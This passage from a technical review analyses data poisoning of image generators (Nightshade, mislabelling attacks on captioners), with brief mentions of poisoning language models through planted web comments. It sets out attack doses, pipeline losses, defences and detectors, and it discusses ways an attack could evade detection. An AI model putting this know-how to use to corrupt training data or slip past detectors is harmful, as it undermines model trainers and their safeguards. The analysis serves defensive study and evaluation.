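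The 2% experiment is therefore the most relevant evidence, despite its small scale. Shan and colleagues used an image generator and an ordinary word, directly varied the amount of clean data for that word, and found that more clean pictures required more poison.

Model implosion would be even harder to achieve at web scale. In the small model trained from scratch, serious damage took 50,000 poisoned images, spread over 500 concepts, alongside a million clean ones. The same proportion in LAION-Aesthetic would be 30 million images. The 2% rule gives a lower estimate, but poisoning 500 concepts with 20,000 images each would still take 10 million.

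Research on language models also suggests that general damage depends on the share of bad data. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained pairs of clean and poisoned models and compared their perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text. The relative increase $\Delta$ was roughly

$$\Delta \approx C\,\varepsilon^{a}$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the share of poison and $C$ and $a$ are constants for a given model and stage of training. They prove that under smooth mathematical conditions $a$ would generally be 2, so a tenth of the poison would do a hundredth of the damage. In their experiments, $a$ was not a whole number, and it drifted with the model's size and the length of training. They attribute this to rare but informative examples in the data, which smooth theories leave out. Whatever the exact exponent, the damage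 shrinks as clean data dilutes the poison.

### Losses between posting and training

All these estimates count only images that reach training. Shan and colleagues think it highly likely that scrapers will miss a large share of the images artists post.

Graf and colleagues measured such losses for text that outsiders plant in the comment sections of web pages. They multiply the chances of passing each stage:

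$$P(\text{included}) = P(\text{posted}) \times P(\text{captured}) \times P(\text{not filtered})$$

About 3.4% of pages had comment sections. Of the comments inserted into saved copies of such pages, 71.9% survived text extraction, and 5.5% of those passed the filters for length, language and quality. Multiplied together, these rates give an overall chance of 0.13%. Image owners control their own pages, so the first rate doesn't apply to them, but the other two still leave a chance of only about 4%.

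Images go through different filters, but the losses in the LAION data were of the same order. About 12% of the candidate pairs survived the CLIP step. LAION-Aesthetic comes almost entirely from the English part of LAION-5B, according to Carlini and colleagues, and is about a quarter of that part's size. Together, these steps keep roughly 3% of the English candidates. If dragon pictures passed at the average rate, owners would have to post about 410,000 poisoned ones to get 12,500 into the dataset.

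Poisoned images would probably do better than that, since the candidates include many logos, banners and product shots, and the aesthetic filter is meant to favour attractive pictures. But visible Nightshade artefacts might lower a picture's aesthetic score. More selective filtering also leaves fewer clean images to compete with the poisoned ones. The version of LAION-Aesthetic that Udandarao and colleagues examined had only about 161 million pairs, judging by their count of mismatches. At the same frequencies, poisoning "dragon" would then take about 3,350 images instead of 12,500, but each would have a smaller chance of getting in.

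Some pictures never reach a filter because the crawler does not collect them. Graf and colleagues note that many sites block crawlers with robots.txt or limits on traffic. If an owner does this and also uses Nightshade, the poisoned images reach only the scrapers that ignore the request. The owner may want exactly that, but fewer poisoned images get into training data as a result.

Some images disappear after a dataset has listed them. Carlini and colleagues compared later downloads of LAION-400M with the original release. Within about five months, 175 million of its 408 million images no longer closely matched the originals, and four months later the number had risen to 183 million. The cause was often innocent, such as a domain going up for sale. Owners can also replace listed images with poisoned copies, but those copies are as likely as any other image to disappear before the next trainer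 downloads them.

Compression or cropping may weaken the poison in images that reach the training set, although Nightshade's developers say that the effects persist. Yao and colleagues argue that such processing often disrupts hidden patterns in images but leaves captions intact. A dragon picture that has lost all its poison adds to the clean data that counteracts other poisoned images.

Deduplication, the removal of repeated items, is less of a threat. It made no difference to the planted comments in Graf and colleagues' test, and Nightshade images made from different pictures are not duplicates. But one drawing posted on five sites would probably count only once. Trainers may also rewrite the captions or run software that looks for poison, and either could remove far more of the poison than the ordinary filters do.

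Poison that survives all this can still fade during preference tuning, which many companies now use after the main training. In this stage, the model generates pictures and learns to favour the kind that people rate highly. *The Alignment Illusion* lists 14 popular image generators released since mid-2023. None is known to have used preference tuning before May 2025, but every model released since August 2025 with a public technical report has used it.

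In the same paper, clean preference tuning weakened an earlier attack. The researchers first poisoned Stable Diffusion 3.5 so that it drew Donald Trump when asked for a joker. They then tuned it on varied joker prompts, using software that scores pictures as people would, and the false association gradually weakened. This makes sense, because a picture of the wrong subject should score low. Graf and colleagues saw something similar in language models. After fine-tuning on clean conversations, their smallest model kept about 40% of the shift towards the favoured company, but the two largest kept less than 15%.

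The joker test favoured the defender because the tuning prompts were all about the poisoned word. A company that did not know which words were poisoned would have to use its usual prompts. Those would almost certainly include dogs, but they might well omit a minor art style or the name of a little-known character, and such concepts take the fewest images to poison.

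## Automatic captions, newer model designs and mislabelling attacks

The models in the Nightshade experiments learned mostly from captions found on the web. Many trainers now run each scraped picture through a vision-language model, which takes in images and outputs text, and train on the resulting description instead. This practice, called recaptioning, matters for poisoning because every attack described so far depends on a false link between a picture's features and its caption.

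### How common machine-written captions are

Wu and colleagues in Chicago reviewed the papers and official documentation for 13 popular image generators released between October 2022 and October 2024. For three of them (SDXL, Lumina-T2X and FLUX), they found nothing concrete about the training data or the captions. Of the other ten, only the two oldest, Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.1, relied on web captions. The other eight, starting with OpenAI's DALL-E 3 in 2023, used machine-written captions. OpenAI and Google used their own captioning programs, and the other developers used publicly available ones. Nine of the ten also trained on images from the internet, so machine captioning has not replaced scraping.

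The survey shows whether a developer used machine-written captions, but not what share of the pictures had them. A developer who kept the web captions for some pictures would still be vulnerable to dirty labels in that part of the data.

More recent sources suggest that machine captioning has become even more important. *Visual Generation in the New Era* (2026), a survey of the field, describes better machine captions as the main source of improvement in image generators over the past two years, ahead of new architectures. Its examples include Z-Image, a model with 6 billion parameters that competes with models of over 20 billion. *MONET* (2026) describes an open training dataset whose makers recaptioned pictures with four programs because the web captions were often unreliable and sometimes unrelated to the pictures.

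### What a new caption does to each kind of poison

Suppose someone wants a model to draw cats for the word "dog". The table includes the mislabelling attack, which Wu and colleagues designed for use against trainers who replace image captions with automatic ones.

| Kind of poison | What people see in the picture | Web caption | Machine caption | Features used in training | Result of recaptioning |
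|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dirty-label | Cat | "dog" | "cat" | Cat | Removes the poison |
| Nightshade | Dog | "dog" | "dog" | Close to a cat's | Leaves the poison in place |
| Mislabelling attack | Cat | "cat" | "dog" | Cat | Creates the poison |

Recaptioning completely defeats dirty-label poisoning if the captioner is accurate. A mislabelled picture of a cat, for example, becomes a useful training image of a cat. A Nightshade image still works as poison if the captioner describes what people see in it, because the poison is in the image rather than the caption.

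Shan and colleagues tested this in the Nightshade paper. They replaced all the original captions with ones written by BLIP, an early captioning program, and trained both SDXL and the small model on the result. The attack success rate fell by less than 6 percentage points, because BLIP's captions for the poisoned images usually still contained the targeted concept or a related one.

The test used 300 poisoned images per concept, according to Shan's dissertation, and at that dose the success rate hardly depends on the exact number. On SDXL, cutting the dose from 300 images to 100 lowered the success rate by only 12 points. If BLIP had made half of the poisoned images harmless, one would expect a fall of roughly six points. So recaptioning did not stop a large attack, but it may have removed a good deal of the poison. A test with 50 or 100 images would have shown how much.

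### Whether current captioners would behave the same way

Shan and colleagues thought that this defence would need a captioner robust enough to write correct text for poisoned images, but it is hard to see how correct text would help the trainer. The correct text for a Nightshade picture of a dog is "dog", which is the caption that makes the poison work. A captioner that mistook the picture for a cat would help the trainer more, because its caption would match the cat-like features. In this respect, more accurate captioners should make Nightshade more effective.

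Nightshade's alteration is also unlikely to mislead a captioner by accident. Wu and colleagues altered pictures to mislead one captioner, and those pictures misled other captioners less than 1% of the time. Nightshade's alteration is aimed at a different type of network, the image encoder of a generator, so it is presumably even less likely to mislead a captioner.

But modern captions are long, and that could weaken the poison. Nightshade selects captions that contain little besides "dog". *MONET* prompted one captioner to describe the main objects, their relationships, the scene and the style. A picture originally captioned "a photo of a dog" might get a new caption about a brown terrier in a red collar, asleep on a striped sofa. The network would then connect the cat-like features with the terrier, the collar and the sofa as well, and the effect on "dog" would probably be smaller.

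Recaptioning also improves the clean data that competes with the poison. Web captions often don't mention a dog that is clearly visible in the picture, but an automatic captioner usually does. The model then learns the word "dog" from more clean pictures and fewer wrong captions. If the 2% rule holds, an attacker would need another 20 poisoned pictures for every extra 1,000 clean ones captioned with "dog" or a related word.

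Recaptioning probably hinders image owners most when they try to poison rare names, such as those of little-known characters, which would otherwise be among the easiest concepts to poison. It discards the tag that the University of Chicago's guide tells artists to put in the alt text or near the picture. This doesn't matter for a picture of a dog, which a captioner would still call a dog. But a captioner might describe Supergirl as a woman in a red cape, and the poison would then affect other words. *VIVECaption* (Ananth, Liu and Cai, 2026), a technical report from Adobe, reports that adding a specially trained character detector made captions match their pictures significantly better, which suggests that ordinary captioners are not very good at naming characters.

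As of late 2026, no published experiment appears to have trained a model on Nightshade images with captions from a current captioner. Such a test would need only a small update to a model and a few hundred poisoned images.

### Pictures that lead the captioner to write the wrong thing

A mislabelling attack targets the captioner instead of the image encoder. Wu and colleagues start with, for example, a photograph of a statue and adjust its pixels until the captioner's internal features for it resemble those of a cat photograph. The captioner then describes a cat, though a person still sees a statue. In most of their tests, they limited the change in any colour value to 16 on a scale of 0 to 255.

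They tested this on three open captioners that developers of image generators have used, with 25 concept pairs from each of two picture collections. An attempt counted as a success only if the new caption named the false concept and left out the true one, and CLIP scored it as closer to a picture of the false concept.

| Captioner | Mislabelled pictures, LAION-Aesthetic | Mislabelled pictures, Photo-Concept-Bucket |
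|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 73% | 89% |
| xGen-MM (also called BLIP-3) | 71% | 93% |
| CogVLM | 72% | 91% |

The second collection is mostly detailed photographs, whereas many LAION pictures show a single object on a white background. Wu and colleagues suggest that plain pictures make the changes harder to hide, which is also a weakness of Nightshade. CogVLM's captions for altered pictures fitted the false concept almost as well as its captions for real pictures of that concept, whether they asked it for twenty words or for as much detail as possible.

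The training experiments described earlier, in which mislabelled pictures had success rates of 94% to 99% on three generators, used only pictures that had already misled the captioner. If 72% of altered pictures mislead it, an owner would have to post about 175 to get the 125 false captions per concept used in those experiments. The other 50 would get correct captions and would not weaken the attack.

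The rates in the table are for an attacker who has a copy of the trainer's captioner. An attacker could realistically get a copy of the public captioners that most developers in the survey used, but not of OpenAI's or Google's. Wu and colleagues therefore also prepared a stronger version of the attack without using the captioner they were attacking. It misled LLaVA 73% of the time and xGen-MM 81% of the time, but CogVLM only 19%. They attribute the low rate to CogVLM's newer and differently trained image network, which suggests that captioners could become harder to mislead as their designs change.

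Wu and colleagues also tried this version on two commercial captioning services. Microsoft's mislabelled 42% of the pictures and Google's 45%. The higher figure in their summary, over 73%, is how often Stable Diffusion 2.1 drew the wrong thing after they trained it only on pictures that had already misled a service. The rate was 82% with Microsoft's captions and 73% with Google's. These tests used the four pairs of concepts that had been easiest to mislabel, so typical concepts would probably give lower rates. It is also unclear how closely the services resemble the captioners that companies use on their own training data. Wu and colleagues reported the weakness to both companies, and Microsoft replied that it had no security impact.

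Nightshade uses pictures of dragons to spoil the word "dragon". In a mislabelling attack, a picture of a dragon might instead get a caption about a car, so the model would learn to draw dragons when asked for cars. The artist's picture would no longer help the model learn to draw dragons on request, but it would not damage the word "dragon" either. Artists would also have to agree on which false words to use for their pictures to have a combined effect. If a trainer kept the original web captions, a picture altered for a mislabelling attack would act as an ordinary training picture, whereas a Nightshade image would still be poisoned.

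Wu and colleagues said in 2025 that they were developing Hemlock, a version for artists. In September 2026, the home page of the University of Chicago's *Glaze and Nightshade* project listed Glaze, WebGlaze and Nightshade but not Hemlock.

### The cost of protecting captions

A trainer can clean up the copy of a picture that goes to the captioner and still train on the original. Wu and colleagues used CogVLM and the same four pairs of concepts to test three ways of doing this that take little compute.

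| Treatment before captioning | Pictures mislabelled | Attack success rate after training |
|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression | 0% | 4% |
| Blurring | 11% | 9% |
| Added noise | 26% | 58% |

An unpoisoned model failed about 9% of the time, so compression and blurring removed the effect entirely. But Wu and colleagues then designed a version of the attack with such defences in mind, and it raised the success rate against compression to 94%. Cheap treatment therefore protects a trainer only from owners who have not prepared for it. (Trainers can also check whether captions fit their pictures, which is a matter of detection.)

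DiffPure, a more thorough treatment, adds noise to a picture and then uses a diffusion model to remove the noise, along with most of the hidden alteration. It cut mislabelling to 1.7%, even for the improved attack, but also removed detail that the captioner needed. The average CLIP similarity between the captions and the original pictures fell from 0.31 to 0.24. Trainers commonly discard pairs below 0.2, so they would have lost more than a quarter of the training set.

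Wu and colleagues tested the effect on a generator by putting 12,500 clean pictures through DiffPure, captioning them and using the results to update Stable Diffusion 2.1. When they prompted the updated model for two small birds on rocks by the sea, the image contained no birds. A prompt for a man and a woman talking at a table produced an image with an extra person.

This probably overstates somewhat the damage that the treatment causes. The DiffPure model dates from 2022 and was trained on ImageNet, so a newer one might preserve more detail. The paper's main text also suggests that the generator was trained on the treated pictures themselves. If so, some of the damage came from the pictures rather than the captions, and a trainer could avoid that part by treating only the copies given to the captioner.

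DiffPure is slow as well. It took more than 26 days to treat 50,000 pictures on one Nvidia Titan RTX, or about 45 seconds each. That is half the time Nightshade needs to poison a picture on the same type of card, but the trainer has to treat every picture, poisoned or not. At that speed, one card would take about 850 years to treat the 600 million pictures in LAION-Aesthetic. A large company could spread the work over thousands of faster processors, but this would still be expensive for a problem that may affect very few of the pictures.

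Some trainers already use several captioners to improve quality. The developers of SANA, an image generator from Nvidia, had several programs caption each picture, then chose one caption at random, with better odds for those that CLIP scored highly. Wu and colleagues imitated this with three captioners. When the choice was largely random, 38% of the altered pictures got false captions, about what would be expected if the attack had misled only one of the three captioners. The poisoned model still failed 60% of the time. When the software always chose the highest-scoring caption, 99% of the altered pictures got false captions and the model failed 84% of the time.

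The trainer faces the same trade-off here. Always choosing the best-scoring caption improves the clean data but lets more poison through, while choosing at random does the reverse. The 84% is lower than the 94% in the compression test, although nearly every altered picture got a false caption. Wu and colleagues think the figure is lower because the clean pictures had better captions. If they are right, better captions for clean pictures should also work against Nightshade.

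### Poison made for one encoder and used on another

Unlike a mislabelled picture, a Nightshade image works only if its alteration shifts the features that the trainer's encoder extracts. The Nightshade paper reported that the poison transferred well between the four models it tested, but Wu and colleagues later expected clean-label poison to have little effect on models other than the one it was made for.

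Research on other poisons partly supports the later view. According to *When and Where do Data Poisons Attack Textual Inversion*, poison made with Stable Diffusion 1.5 worked about as well on version 2.1, which has the same encoder, but transferred poorly to SDXL, whose encoder has retrained parameters. In the Nightshade paper, however, poison made with Stable Diffusion 2 had a 78% success rate on SDXL. The two results do not strictly contradict each other, because the later study concerned textual inversion, which fine-tunes only the encoding of one new word, and many of its poisons targeted the denoising network.

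The scoring may also explain part of the difference. Nightshade's transfer test would still record a success if an alteration carried over well enough to ruin the images of dogs but didn't turn them into cats.

The encoder seems to be the weak point of these models. *Towards Robust Defense against Customization via Protective Perturbation Resistant to Diffusion-based Purification* (2025) tested an attack that altered the compressed features directly, so it could not exploit the encoder. This made the attack much weaker, because the denoising network resists small changes to its input. Nightshade's success on DeepFloyd, which has no such encoder, is therefore even more puzzling.

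Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Variational Autoencoders with Smooth Robust Latent Encoding*, showed that much can depend on the encoder. They further trained the standard Stable Diffusion encoder on 100,000 pictures that they had altered to disrupt it, so that the decoder could rebuild the original pictures from the encoder's features. The training also kept the features of clean pictures close to what they had been, so that existing denoising networks could still use them.

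They then updated a diffusion model on 10,000 images, with varying amounts of Nightshade poison. The attack succeeded easily with the standard encoder, even when the poisoned share was low, but had little success with the hardened encoder, even when the alterations were strong enough to be clearly visible. In one example, a poisoned model drew a car for "cake" with the standard encoder and a cake with the hardened one. This seems to be the closest any outside group has come to repeating Nightshade's main experiment, and it confirms that a small amount of poison works when a model is updated on a small set of images.

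It also suggests a defence that takes little compute, since the extra training took only 5,000 steps and does not slow the model down afterwards. Lee and colleagues found no loss of quality when they trained a generator with the new encoder. But they trained it only briefly, and its pictures were poor with either encoder (the FID was about 91), so the test might have missed a small loss that would show up in a good model. Poison made specifically for the hardened encoder might also be more effective.

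### Generators since SDXL

Newer open generators have changed in two ways that could affect poisoning. The first is the denoising network. *BlurGuard* (2025) explains that Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX.1-dev use a transformer that handles text and image features together, and that they learn by flow matching, in which the network learns which way to move at each point on the path from noise to picture instead of predicting the noise. This change gives trainers little protection, judging by the 99% success rate of mislabelled pictures on FLUX.

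The image encoder has changed too, and this is more of a problem for Nightshade. Stable Diffusion 3 has a different encoder from SDXL, and *VOID* (2026) compares how strongly several encoders react to small changes in a picture. The measure is the Lipschitz constant, the smallest number $K$ for which

$$\lVert F(x) - F(x') \rVert \le K\,\lVert x - x' \rVert$$

holds for every pair of pictures $x$ and $x'$, where $F$ gives the encoder's features. A small constant means that small changes to the picture can shift the features only a little. The constant was 0.67 for the first Stable Diffusion encoder, 0.86 for SDXL's and 0.63 for Stable Diffusion 3's. By this measure, the newest of the three is only slightly less sensitive than the first, so an alteration made for it might work nearly as well. The comparison is rough, because different encoders can put their features on different scales. It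 also leaves open whether an alteration made for an older encoder would affect a newer one.

Keeping the encoder fixed is still a practice with newer designs. *CAPEval* (2026), a study of captioning, trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and Qwen-Image, another recent open model, on different sets of captions. It adjusted only the denoising transformer and left the image and text encoders unchanged. Anyone who wanted to poison such a model could therefore download its encoder and design image alterations for it. *BlurGuard* used a similar method to protect pictures against AI editing. It made separate alterations for Stable Diffusion 2.1, Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX.1-dev, and these did better than earlier protections on nearly every measure.

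No published test of Nightshade appears to cover Stable Diffusion 3, FLUX or Qwen-Image. Shan's dissertation of August 2025 reports results for the same four models as the original paper. The University of Chicago has not announced a new version of the app since April 2024, so an owner who runs Nightshade today is relying on its alterations to carry over to encoders that its developers have never publicly tested.

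## Tests of detection and filtering by trainers

A poisoned image does no harm if the trainer detects it and leaves it out of the training data, even if it works perfectly against the trainer's encoder. Shan and colleagues tested several general-purpose filters on Nightshade images in their own paper, and each filter with measured results missed more than half of the poisoned images. In 2025, another group reported that a detector built specifically for Nightshade and similar tools missed about one poisoned image in 5,000.

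Recall, also called the true-positive rate, is the share of poisoned images that a filter flags. The false-positive rate is the share of clean images that it flags, and the true-negative rate is the share that it lets through. Precision is the share of flagged images that are poisoned.

### General-purpose filters

| Filter | Kind of poison | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| High training loss | Nightshade | 73% | 47% |
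| Image-text alignment | Nightshade | 63% | 47% |
| Image-text alignment | Dirty-label | 91% | 89% |
| Gradient outliers | Nightshade | – | Under 32% |

The figures for the loss and alignment filters were measured at a false-positive rate of 10%. Flagging 10% of all images at random would find 10% of the poison, so both filters do better than chance, but not well enough.

The loss filter uses the training objective. The trainer runs every image-caption pair through a clean model, records how badly it predicts the added noise, and discards the pairs with the largest errors. For example, a Nightshade image with a caption about a dog may have features close to a cat's, so the caption misleads the network and the error should be large. Large errors don't single out poisoned images, though, because a model also predicts badly on the many pairs in ordinary web data with unusual images or wrong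 captions.

The alignment filter is the CLIP check from the LAION pipeline with a different threshold. It works well on dirty labels, since a picture of a cat is a poor match for the word "dog". Nightshade's alteration targets the generator's image encoder, and CLIP still represents an altered picture of a dog mostly as a dog. A trainer could probably do better by training an alignment model on features from the generator's own encoder, where the mismatch should appear, but the filter would have to learn what clean dogs and cats look like in those features.

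A gradient filter computes how each image would change the network and flags the images whose gradients differ most from the rest. It found less than a third of the poisoned images, possibly because it looks for individual outliers. If Shan and colleagues are right about why Nightshade is so strong, its images stand out because their gradients agree with one another, and a single gradient need not look unusual. A filter that looked for suspiciously consistent groups of images within one concept might find more of them, but it would require a lot of computation because each gradient in a large generator has billions of entries.

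Shan and colleagues also considered monitoring how often each concept appears in the data, since a sudden rise in captions about dogs, for example, could be a sign of an attack. The rise would be easy to detect in a small update. By the earlier estimate, 100,000 new images include about 226 related to a typical concept, so 100 poisoned ones would increase that number by 44%, while chance alone would usually change it by about $\sqrt{226} \approx 15$, or 7%.

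In a training set the size of LAION-Aesthetic, the 2% rule increases the number of images for a word by only 2%. Chance variation would be much smaller (about 0.13% for the 624,000 images related to "dragon"), but a popular film or one newly scraped fantasy-art site could easily have a larger effect. An alarm would identify only the word, not the poisoned images. It could still be useful, because the trainer could then apply slower or stricter filters to the images for that word alone.

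A filter that finds 47% of the poison may not protect the model. If it removes 47% of 300 poisoned images, 159 are left, and in the main experiments 100 were enough for a success rate of 85% on SDXL. Combining filters helps less than one might expect. If the loss, alignment and gradient filters made their mistakes independently, the number of poisoned images that got past all three would be at least

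$$300 \times 0.53 \times 0.53 \times 0.68 \approx 57$$

In the main experiments, 50 images gave success rates of 70–80%. The first two filters alone would meanwhile discard 19% of the clean data.

### What a 10% false-positive rate means at web scale

A filter with a 10% false-positive rate would discard 60 million clean images from the 600 million in LAION-Aesthetic. If the dataset also contained 12,500 poisoned dragon images, the number that the 2% rule gives, the filter would find about 5,900 of them at 47% recall. Only about one in 10,000 discarded images would then be poisoned, a precision of about 0.01%, compared with 73% in the table.

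The difference comes from the share of poison in the data. If $\pi$ is that share, $r$ the recall and $f$ the false-positive rate, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{r\pi}{r\pi + f(1-\pi)}$$

Recall is measured on poisoned images and the false-positive rate on clean ones, so both can carry over to a new dataset if its images are similar. Precision also depends on the share of images that are poisoned. The table shows the loss filter's precision at several such shares.

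| Share of poisoned images | Precision of the loss filter |
|---|---|
| 37% | 73% |
| 1% | 4.5% |
| 0.1% | 0.5% |
| 0.002% (12,500 in 600 million) | 0.01% |

By the same formula, a precision of 73% at these rates implies that about 37% of the images in the loss test were poisoned. For the alignment test, the share is about 27% with Nightshade and 53% with dirty labels. Either the mixtures differed or the 10% is a round figure. Using such a high share of poisoned images is a sensible way to measure recall, but it makes precision look far better than it would be on the web.

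Trainers already throw away most of the images they collect, as the LAION pipeline did, so when the loss filter discards 60 million clean images, the number matters less than which images they are. The model might even improve if the filter mainly removed pictures with wrong captions, but removing pictures of rare subjects that the model does not yet draw well, such as ocarinas, would make it even weaker at those subjects.

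Even a mediocre filter also makes an attack harder. Removing 47% of the poison and 10% of the clean images reduces the ratio of poisoned to clean images to

$$\frac{0.53}{0.90} \approx 0.59$$

of what it was. If the 2% rule holds, the attack on "dragon" would then need about 21,200 poisoned images instead of 12,500. That is a real obstacle for people who have to find thousands of willing dragon painters, though it would not stop a group that could already supply many more than it needed.

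A trainer can reduce false positives by raising the threshold, but the filter may then miss far more of the poison. *The Alignment Illusion* gives an example from a different kind of poisoning, in which the attacker corrupts the data that teaches a generator which pictures people prefer. One filter measured how far each preferred picture's features lay from those of typical clean data. Given a random poisoned example and a random clean one, it would rank the poisoned one as more unusual about 81% of the time. But when the threshold allowed only 1% of clean examples to be flagged, the filter found just 6.4% of the poison. On 600 million images, a 1% false-positive rate would still mean six million images wrongly flagged.

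### A detector trained on the tool's own output

All these filters test for consequences of poisoning, such as a caption that does not fit, whereas *LightShed* (Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues, 2025) tests for the alteration to the image itself. Trainers can run its detector without knowing which concept is under attack, and bad web captions cannot affect it because it uses only the image.

Nightshade is free to download, so anyone can run it on ordinary pictures to make as many training examples as they like. Each example pairs an original with its altered copy, and subtracting one from the other gives the exact alteration. At 94 seconds per image, one high-end graphics card could make 10,000 pairs in just under 11 days.

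LightShed learns from such examples with an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and builds an output from the compressed version. Here, the output is an estimate of the alteration. According to Martin and colleagues, who later ran the finished detector, the first half of the network suppresses the picture's content and the second half reconstructs the pattern that the tool added. For a clean picture, the output should be almost blank.

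To turn this estimate into a yes or no, the software computes its Shannon entropy, a measure of how varied the values are:

$$H = -\sum_k p_k \log_2 p_k$$

Here $p_k$ is the share of the estimate's pixels that have the value $k$. The entropy $H$ is zero if every pixel has the same value. LightShed flags a picture when $H$ is above about 0.07. An estimate that is blank except for about one pixel in a hundred roughly reaches this low threshold.

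The method works only if the alterations have something in common. Foerster told Fast Company Middle East that the poison looks different from image to image, but "it's still the same process that is applied". Every Nightshade image comes from the same kind of search against the same encoder, and the search leaves regular traces. Martin and colleagues found that the detector's second and third layers responded most strongly to these traces, while the deeper layers hardly responded. A small number of channels in the second and third layers accounted for most of the response. This suggests that the detector recognises a texture and makes little use of what the picture shows.

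On Nightshade images, Foerster and colleagues measured a true-positive rate of 99.98% and a true-negative rate of 100%. A filter with that true-positive rate would miss only two or three of 12,500 poisoned dragon images. Owners would have to post more than 60 million to get 12,500 past it, far more than with the general-purpose filters.

Foerster and colleagues also report that a single trained model recognised the output of several protection tools, including Glaze. According to Martin and colleagues, the model still worked when people combined tools or moderately processed the pictures afterwards. This matters because images on the web have often been compressed or resized. But the LightShed project page describes detection as finding "known poisoning techniques", and it is easier to recognise several tools from the training examples than one that was absent from them.

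### How much a perfect score can establish

A true-negative rate of 100% means that the detector raised no false alarms in the test. It does not mean that the false-positive rate is zero. If the true rate is $p$, the chance of seeing no false alarms among $N$ clean images is $(1-p)^N$. Setting this to 5% gives

$$(1-p)^N = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{N}$$

So after a clean run on $N$ images, one can say with 95% confidence that the false-positive rate is below about $3/N$.

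The other reported rate, 99.98%, must reflect at least 4,000 poisoned images if it comes from a single test, because one miss among fewer would give a rate that rounds to 99.97% or less. The table shows what a perfect score on various numbers of clean images would establish. The last column again assumes 12,500 poisoned images among 600 million.

| Clean images with no false alarm | Upper bound on the false-positive rate | Clean images discarded from 600 million, at most | Precision, at least |
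|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 0.075% | 450,000 | 3% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 180,000 | 6% |
| 144,000 | 0.002% | 12,500 | 50% |
| 1 million | 0.0003% | 1,800 | 87% |

A test on 4,000 clean images therefore could not rule out the possibility that nearly all the images the detector flagged on the web would be clean. This would be a serious problem for someone who wanted to count Nightshade images online or prove that a particular artist had used the tool, but it hardly matters to a trainer. Discarding 450,000 of 600 million images removes less than one in a thousand, including practically all the poisoned ones.

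A more important weakness of the $3/N$ rule is that it assumes the test images are a random sample of the images on which the trainer will use the detector. The web contains scans of textured paper, grainy night photographs, screenshots and repeatedly compressed pictures. A trainer would learn little about how the detector performs on these from a test set of high-quality photographs, however large.

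### What another group found

Martin and colleagues at the University of California, Davis, who did not help build LightShed, tested the finished detector on 288 images without changing its settings. They made the images by adding six kinds of noise to one clean picture, using six masks and eight levels of strength. The noise included patterns produced by Nightshade and Glaze, as well as artificial noise.

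| Noise added to the picture | Average entropy of the estimate | Images flagged |
|---|---|---|
| From Nightshade | 1.271 | 93.8% |
| From Glaze | 0.908 | 50.0% |
| From Nightshade followed by Glaze | 2.460 | 100% |
| Random (Gaussian) noise | 2.418 | 77.1% |
| Random noise, enlarged 2 times | 0.164 | 41.7% |
| Random noise, enlarged 4 times | 0.002 | 0% |

The 93.8% detection rate and LightShed's 99.98% measure different things, so the lower figure does not show a failure to reproduce the higher one. Each row should cover 48 images, so 93.8% means that the detector caught 45. All 48 were made from a single picture, with Nightshade's pattern masked and often weakened, whereas an artist would post the full alteration. The three misses are therefore not evidence that the detector would miss 6% of real Nightshade images.

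Detection does depend on the strength of the noise, though. Across all six kinds of noise, the detector flagged 30.6% of the images at the faintest level and 72.2% at the fifth and sixth of the eight levels. This suggests that Nightshade's low-intensity setting might be harder to detect, but that setting also weakens the poison.

The result for random noise is less favorable to LightShed. The detector flagged random noise, which poisons nothing, more than three-quarters of the time, more often than it flagged noise from Glaze. Photographs taken in poor light have somewhat similar noise. If 1% of the pictures in LAION-Aesthetic were grainy enough to be flagged at the same rate, the detector would discard about 4.6 million clean images. A trainer could still tolerate that loss, since it is less than 1% of the data, but it is ten times the largest number in the table of upper bounds. Martin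 and colleagues did not measure the false-positive rate on ordinary clean pictures, which would be the obvious next test.

The University of Chicago advises artists to use both tools, Nightshade first and then Glaze. In this test, adding Glaze made Nightshade's traces easier to find, and every image was detected.

### Images already posted and detectors still to come

An owner has to choose an alteration before posting an image and cannot change copies that others have downloaded, whereas a trainer can choose its response later. *Purify Once, Edit Freely* (2026) tests image protection under these conditions. The owner commits to a fixed method designed against one model, and the other side can then switch to a different model. Nightshade's newest version dates from April 2024, and the LightShed paper appeared in August 2025. A company that scraped an image between those dates could run LightShed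 on its stored copy before the next training run.

A common reply is that if Nightshade's developers changed the tool, trainers would need a new detector. This may be right, because a detector that has learned one texture may fail on another, as LightShed did with the enlarged noise. On LightShed's project page, Ahmad-Reza Sadeghi, who worked on it, calls the research a chance to "co-evolve defenses". Foerster told the University of Cambridge that the group hoped to help develop better tools for artists.

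But trainers have an advantage in each round, because a new tool has to reach thousands of artists to be useful, and nothing prevents a trainer from downloading it too. The trainer can then make new pairs and retrain the detector, probably within weeks, to catch images posted with the new version. Images posted with the old version remain detectable throughout. Keeping the program on a server, as WebGlaze does for Glaze, would slow the trainer a little, but a trainer could still upload pictures and keep the results.

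The delay can help the owners. If a company has already trained a model on undetected poisoned images, a later detector does not repair that model.

A more promising idea is to vary the alteration so much that a detector has no common texture to learn. Poisoned images must still push a model in the same direction, but many different changes to the pixels have similar effects on the encoder's features. A tool could therefore, in principle, vary the pixels from image to image and still aim for the same cat. The search would then have to meet an extra requirement under the same limit on visible changes, which might make the poison weaker or easier to see.

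In an early test, varying an alteration from image to image did not prevent its detection. Martin, Chan and Ma, in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Training-Time Image Protection in Diffusion Models*, a 2026 workshop paper that extends their earlier study, designed an artificial alteration with random settings for each image and colour channel, and with finer noise in detailed areas than in smooth ones. The unchanged LightShed model, which had never been trained on this alteration, detected it at a rate between those for Glaze and Nightshade. The alteration was only a probe and did not poison anything, so the experiment leaves open whether a real poison could be varied more successfully. The result also applies only to detectors that work by reconstructing the alteration.

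Nightshade's developers could also build a copy of the detector into the search and penalise any change it flags. This standard way to evade a known detector works best when the attacker has the detector's parameters. The LightShed group gives its code to researchers on request, but a company that trained its own version would have no reason to share it. An alteration designed to evade the developers' copy would then have to evade the company's version too.

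### Dropping an image and cleaning it

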